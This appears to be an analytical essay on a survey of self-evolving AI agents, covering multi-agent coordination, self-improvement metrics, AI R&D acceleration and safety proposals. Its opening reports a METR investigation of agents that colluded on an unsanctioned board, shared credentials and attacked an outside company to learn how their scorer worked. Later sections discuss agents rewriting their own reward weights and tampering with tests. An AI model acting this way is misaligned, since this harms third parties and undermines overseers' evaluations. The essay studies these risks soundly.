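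Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for a general way to pass anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The check they were guarding against did not exist, and they could have passed by submitting answers they already had.

The agents organised themselves much as Project Sid's had. The agent that started the board passed its findings to another with the same task and a larger budget. While active, this successor issued about a tenth of all assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The group made rules about who owned a job and who could veto an action, but these did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal.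 Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

Agents also conformed strongly to the group, and of 533 already established on the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers. The investigators had six days and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records. They also had to let OpenAI remove non-public information, though they say the removals hid nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, where OpenAI says agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May.

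Several of the survey's categories fit what these agents did. The closest is secret cooperation against the rules, but Liu and colleagues list it under competition, where the harm is an unfair result. These agents were not rivals, and the victims included an outside company. The false belief about the scorer is an example of an error spreading through a group. Agents also overwrote each other's work, which the survey would class as poor synchronisation. They deliberately shared login details, whereas the survey's category concerns accidental leaks.

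The survey does not cover the danger of agents cooperating successfully. The threats it lists between cooperating agents are all ways for cooperation to fail, through leaks, errors, delays or a hijacked member. In July, no outsider had to hijack an agent, and the group achieved things that METR believes even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. The survey also assumes that a designer or an optimiser decides which agents can communicate. OpenAI had chosen a topology with no links between agents, but the agents still built a hierarchy.

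The agents' similarity probably helped them coordinate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the joint report, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and names the internal prototype as the main model. Agents often understood cryptic messages at once, and the full report suggests that they may have shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Copies of one model may therefore be poor at correcting each other's mistakes in a vote and unusually good at coordinating without permission.

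## Whether self-improvement can sustain itself, and the safeguards proposed

The last chapter of Part II, on scientific discovery, returns to the survey's forecast of a "self-sustaining loop". Liu and colleagues ask whether agents can drive a cycle of innovation that both improves the agents and adds to human knowledge. In this cycle, an agent proposes a hypothesis, tests it by experiment or calculation, stores the result and uses it to choose the next hypothesis. The chapter covers only agents that try to understand nature, not those that try to change it.

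Several systems already run parts of the cycle. ChemAgent proposes answers to chemistry questions, compares them with the known answers and remembers the correct ones. This improved its results by up to 46% on four sets of problems. Genesis, an automated laboratory for yeast biology, can run 1,000 rounds of hypothesis and experiment a day. But people built the laboratory, and ChemAgent can learn only from questions that somebody has already supplied answers to.

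### Measuring an agent's intelligence

Liu and colleagues measure an agent's intelligence by how well it predicts what it does not yet know. Let M be the contents of its memory, and let x be one way the facts outside its memory could turn out. The world gives x the probability P_W(x | M). The agent, whose model of the world has parameters θ, gives it P_θ(x | M). Its intelligence is

IQ = −Σ P_W(x | M) log [P_W(x | M) / P_θ(x | M)]

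where the sum runs over everything still unknown. Without the minus sign, this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence is zero if the agent's predictions match the world exactly and positive otherwise, so the best possible IQ is zero. Logarithms to base 2 give the score in bits.

Suppose only two facts remain unknown. Both are true, and the agent independently gives each a probability of 0.5. The actual probability that both are true is 1 and the agent's is 0.25, so the score is −log₂(1/0.25) = −2 bits. If the agent then looks up the first fact, the score rises to −log₂(1/0.5) = −1 bit, although the model is unchanged and still gives the second fact a probability of 0.5. A better model that gave each fact a probability of 0.9 would have scored about −0.3 bits without any lookup.

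The measure therefore combines how much an agent knows with how well it predicts. Liu and colleagues compare the two to crystallised and fluid intelligence, psychologists' terms for accumulated knowledge and skill at new problems. Nobody can calculate the score for an open scientific question, because that would require the true probabilities. Researchers can estimate it by testing an agent on facts missing from its training data. For example, they can ask whether a certain iron phosphate can exist, since it was reported as a natural mineral only in October 2023.

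### Whether intelligence can fall

Liu and colleagues also prove that an agent's intelligence never falls on average as it acquires knowledge. When the agent observes new data, its expected score afterwards equals its old score plus the KL divergence between the world's probabilities for those data and the agent's own. This divergence cannot be negative, so the expected score cannot fall. In the example, the agent gains exactly the 1 bit it had been missing about the first fact. The agent gains most from results it predicted badly, so Liu and colleagues conclude that scientific agents should be curious and explore.

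The proof is valid, but it rests on conditions that a self-evolving agent can easily break. It averages over results drawn from the real world, so the data must be true. Suppose a faulty instrument reports that the first fact is false, and the agent therefore lowers its probability for the second from 0.5 to 0.1. Its score on the second fact drops from −1 to about −3.3 bits. The invented refund records in the misevolution experiments were false memories of this kind. The agent's probabilities must also be consistent with each other, but a language model may give different answers when a question is reworded.

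The proof also keeps θ fixed, so it applies only to an agent that adds to its memory without changing its model, which is the less worrying kind of self-evolution. If the agent rewrites its model and the new version gives each of the two facts a probability of 0.25, the score falls from −2 to −4 bits. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent can gain more by adjusting θ to fit what it has learned, but the proof does not guarantee that a particular edit will help.

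An agent that met all these conditions could still become more dangerous. The measure doesn't include the agent's goals, so an agent that learns how a bank's login system fails gets the same score whether it reports the flaw to the bank or uses it to steal money.

### The obstacles of 2025

Liu and colleagues did not think agents were ready for fully autonomous self-evolution in March 2025. One obstacle was access to laboratories. Most instruments are designed to be operated by hand, and few have software that lets an agent control them. The survey places autonomous laboratories at levels 4 to 6 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, and notes that people still had to program the room's layout and each device's position into the robots. Better language models alone do not remove this obstacle. However, it hardly affects AI research, because most of those experiments run on computers.

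The second obstacle, weak reasoning, has largely disappeared. The survey reports that no model it lists solved even 2% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult original mathematics problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) notes that by November 2026, AI was solving very hard open problems in mathematics one after another. In science, the survey cites OpenAI's o1, which solved 42.2% of 102 data-analysis tasks. On a different test, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks (EconoTimes, *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions*, 2026). Its agents had up to 12 hours to improve working programs.

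The third obstacle was knowledge that never reaches the training data, such as failed experiments, paywalled papers and experts' rules of thumb for deciding what is worth trying. The 2026 evidence on this obstacle is less encouraging. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. The test is harsh because a good idea that nobody else had would score badly. Hall and Myers found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

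### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now offer the best evidence on whether self-improvement can sustain itself. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, without which the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

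The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors.

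In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well 20 models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems in AI research, with a fixed coding agent running the experiments. They based skill on efficiency, so a model that reached an expert's score with half the computing counted as twice as skilled. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it would need an experiment budget of about 17 hours to match an expert with 40. Models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores still double only about every 14.6 months.

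None of this is yet a closed loop, in which an agent would choose the problem, judge the result, build the improvement into its successor and have that successor run the next round. In TasteVal, people chose the problems and wrote the scoring. METR studied a company whose employees use AI, so its estimate includes the effects of the employees' decisions about what to try.

Thomas Kwa argues that faster coding can increase research output only by a limited amount if other work is a strict bottleneck. For example, if coding takes half of researchers' time and every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportion, instant coding would at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with his model, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

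Whether a self-improvement loop sustains itself depends on how the gains change from round to round. If the first round improves an agent by 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 20 points, however many rounds follow. If each round adds as much as the last, the agent keeps improving. A single measurement showing that the pace has doubled is compatible with either pattern.

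A company can face new risks without a closed loop, though. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The missing discussion of security

The introduction to Part II ends with a promise to discuss "the security concerns associated with agent self-evolution technologies", but the March 2025 version contains no such section. Its four chapters on self-evolution end with the difficulty of combining conflicting sources of knowledge, and Part III begins on the next page. The revised version may also lack the section. The one-paragraph outline of Part II in RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2026), which reprints the book as a series of articles, doesn't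 mention security, though an outline that short could easily leave a section out.

Liu and colleagues discuss some of the same problems in Part IV, warning that further training can undo a model's safety training and that agents may pursue goals that are easier to reach than the intended ones. But they organise the threats by target, such as the language model, the agent's senses, its memory or its contact with other agents, and most of the threats involve an attacker. No chapter or section title in Part IV refers to an agent that damages itself through ordinary improvement. Part III even lists "altering their initial goals" among the ways agents adapt, without discussing whether anyone should approve the new goals.

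The omission matters because self-evolution undermines the usual practice of testing a version of software and then releasing it. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), a literature review, notes that agents that change during deployment weaken the assumption that a system will keep behaving as it did when it was evaluated. In the hybrid scheme described in Part II of the survey, an agent trains offline, adapts online, and periodically consolidates what it has learned in another offline phase. Engineers could run safety tests before each consolidation and discard changes that fail, but Liu and colleagues recommend consolidation only as a way to improve long-term stability and effectiveness.

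### A composite objective

The survey's main proposal for keeping agents aligned is "superalignment". OpenAI used the word in 2023 for the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. Liu and colleagues use it for a design in which an agent's objective has three separate parts:

- The Task Performance Term rewards accurate and efficient work on the immediate task.
- The Goal Adherence Term covers long-term objectives, including safety constraints, ethical considerations and the user's priorities.
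- The Norm Compliance Term enforces ethical and legal limits.

The design is meant to improve on training with a single reward based on human feedback. Such feedback tends to favour what looks right at the moment, and an agent can exploit loopholes in a single score. The survey gives no formula for combining the three terms, but the simplest would be a weighted sum.

In the dinner example, suppose the plan with a nut check scores 0.7 for task performance, 0.8 for goal adherence and 1.0 for norm compliance, while the cheaper plan without the check scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted totals are 0.82 and 0.70, so the agent keeps the check, which a search on price and guests' ratings alone would have deleted. If the agent can adjust the weights and changes them to 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, the totals become 0.745 and 0.90, and the agent drops the check.

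Liu and colleagues recommend that the weights change in response to real-time data while the agent operates. They acknowledge that keeping these adjustments stable is an open problem, and that nobody knows how to let a model update its values without compromising its alignment. They do not say who should control the weights. The design's safety depends on this, since an agent built to their framework can alter its own reward signals. Splitting the objective also still requires a reliable judge of each part, because an agent that can disable the nut check's alarm gets a full score for norm compliance.

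### Scaling laws and lines

The survey then defines a "safety scaling law", the mathematical relationship between a model's capability and the safety measures needed to keep its risk acceptable. The name recalls the scaling laws that predict a model's performance from its size, data and computing. The survey gives no equation for the safety version, and the findings it reports are mixed. More capable commercial models are often less safe, while more capable open-source models tend to be safer. Liu and colleagues also write that model size explains 42% of the variation in safety and data quality explains 68%. These shares add up to 110%, so they must overlap and aren't separate contributions.

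A law of this kind would help engineers decide how much to spend on safety before they train a larger model. It would not have predicted that AFlow's workflow would come to refuse far fewer malware requests while the underlying model stayed the same. To cover self-evolving agents, the law would have to describe the whole agent, and engineers would have to measure it again whenever the agent changed.

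The AI-45° rule, which the survey takes from Chao and colleagues, is a planning principle that capability and safety should advance at the same pace, following the 45-degree line on a chart of one against the other. However, the angle depends on the units. If an agent's success rate on software repairs rises from 20% to 40% and its refusal rate for harmful requests rises from 90% to 95%, safety has fallen behind in percentage points. But the agent's success rate has doubled while the share of harmful requests it accepts has halved, so in relative terms the two appear to have kept pace.

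Red and yellow lines make the rule more concrete. Red lines mark what developers should not allow. The survey lists five: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. They come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. Yellow lines are earlier warning thresholds, beyond which a system needs stricter testing and safeguards.

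The first red line seems to forbid the autonomous self-improvement that Part II calls necessary, and the survey does not address the conflict. Requiring human approval for each improvement, which the scientists' own 2024 statement allows, could resolve it, but the loop would then no longer be autonomous and would save less labour.

These rules have one advantage over a composite objective. People outside the agent apply them, so the agent cannot rewrite a company's decision to stop. It can still undermine that decision by distorting the tests the company relies on, and the OpenAI agents of July 2026 went to great lengths to find out how their test was scored.

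The changes predicted in the survey would make outside checks harder. Liu and colleagues expect the distinction between training and use to disappear gradually, which would leave no finished version to test. They also expect agents to turn human know-how into a form that anyone can copy without limit, and faults would be copied just as easily. Their milestones include general-purpose agents and a network of people and agents whose intelligence grows with its size, but none concerns safety.

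### Rules written for self-evolution

*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang et al., 2025) proposes three laws modelled on Asimov's laws of robotics. "Endure" requires an agent to stay safe and stable through every modification. "Excel" requires it to preserve or improve its performance on existing tasks, subject to the first law. "Evolve" requires it to be able to improve itself autonomously, subject to the first two.

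Because the laws are ranked, they are stricter than a weighted sum. No gain in price or ratings could justify removing the nut check, however those gains were weighted. The laws also apply to each individual change, which is what matters in self-evolution. But they include no method for verifying that a change meets them.

Even a test the agent has not tampered with can miss a gradual decline in safety. Suppose an agent refuses half of the 160 malware requests in a test, and each edit lowers its true refusal rate by 2 percentage points. The standard error of the measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 160), or about 4 points, so comparing each version with the previous one will usually miss the change. After ten edits the true refusal rate has fallen by 20 points, though every edit may have passed. Comparing each version with the original would expose the decline. The original, the test and the permission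 to install updates would all have to be stored where the agent cannot alter them.

### Automating the safety work

If agents change faster than people can check them, some of the checking and repair will have to be automatic. This should be easiest for measurable failures, because an agent can try a method, measure the result and try again, as in other kinds of self-improvement. But someone first has to decide which failures matter and how to measure them.

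*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which safety projects are worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the final test kept 92 pairs of proposals on which they held strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model was only slightly better than chance.

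The researchers may be wrong about some proposals, and a model that disagrees with them may occasionally be right, but nobody can tell when without doing the research. Until models do better on such tests, a company that lets agents choose their own safety projects will still need people to review those choices.
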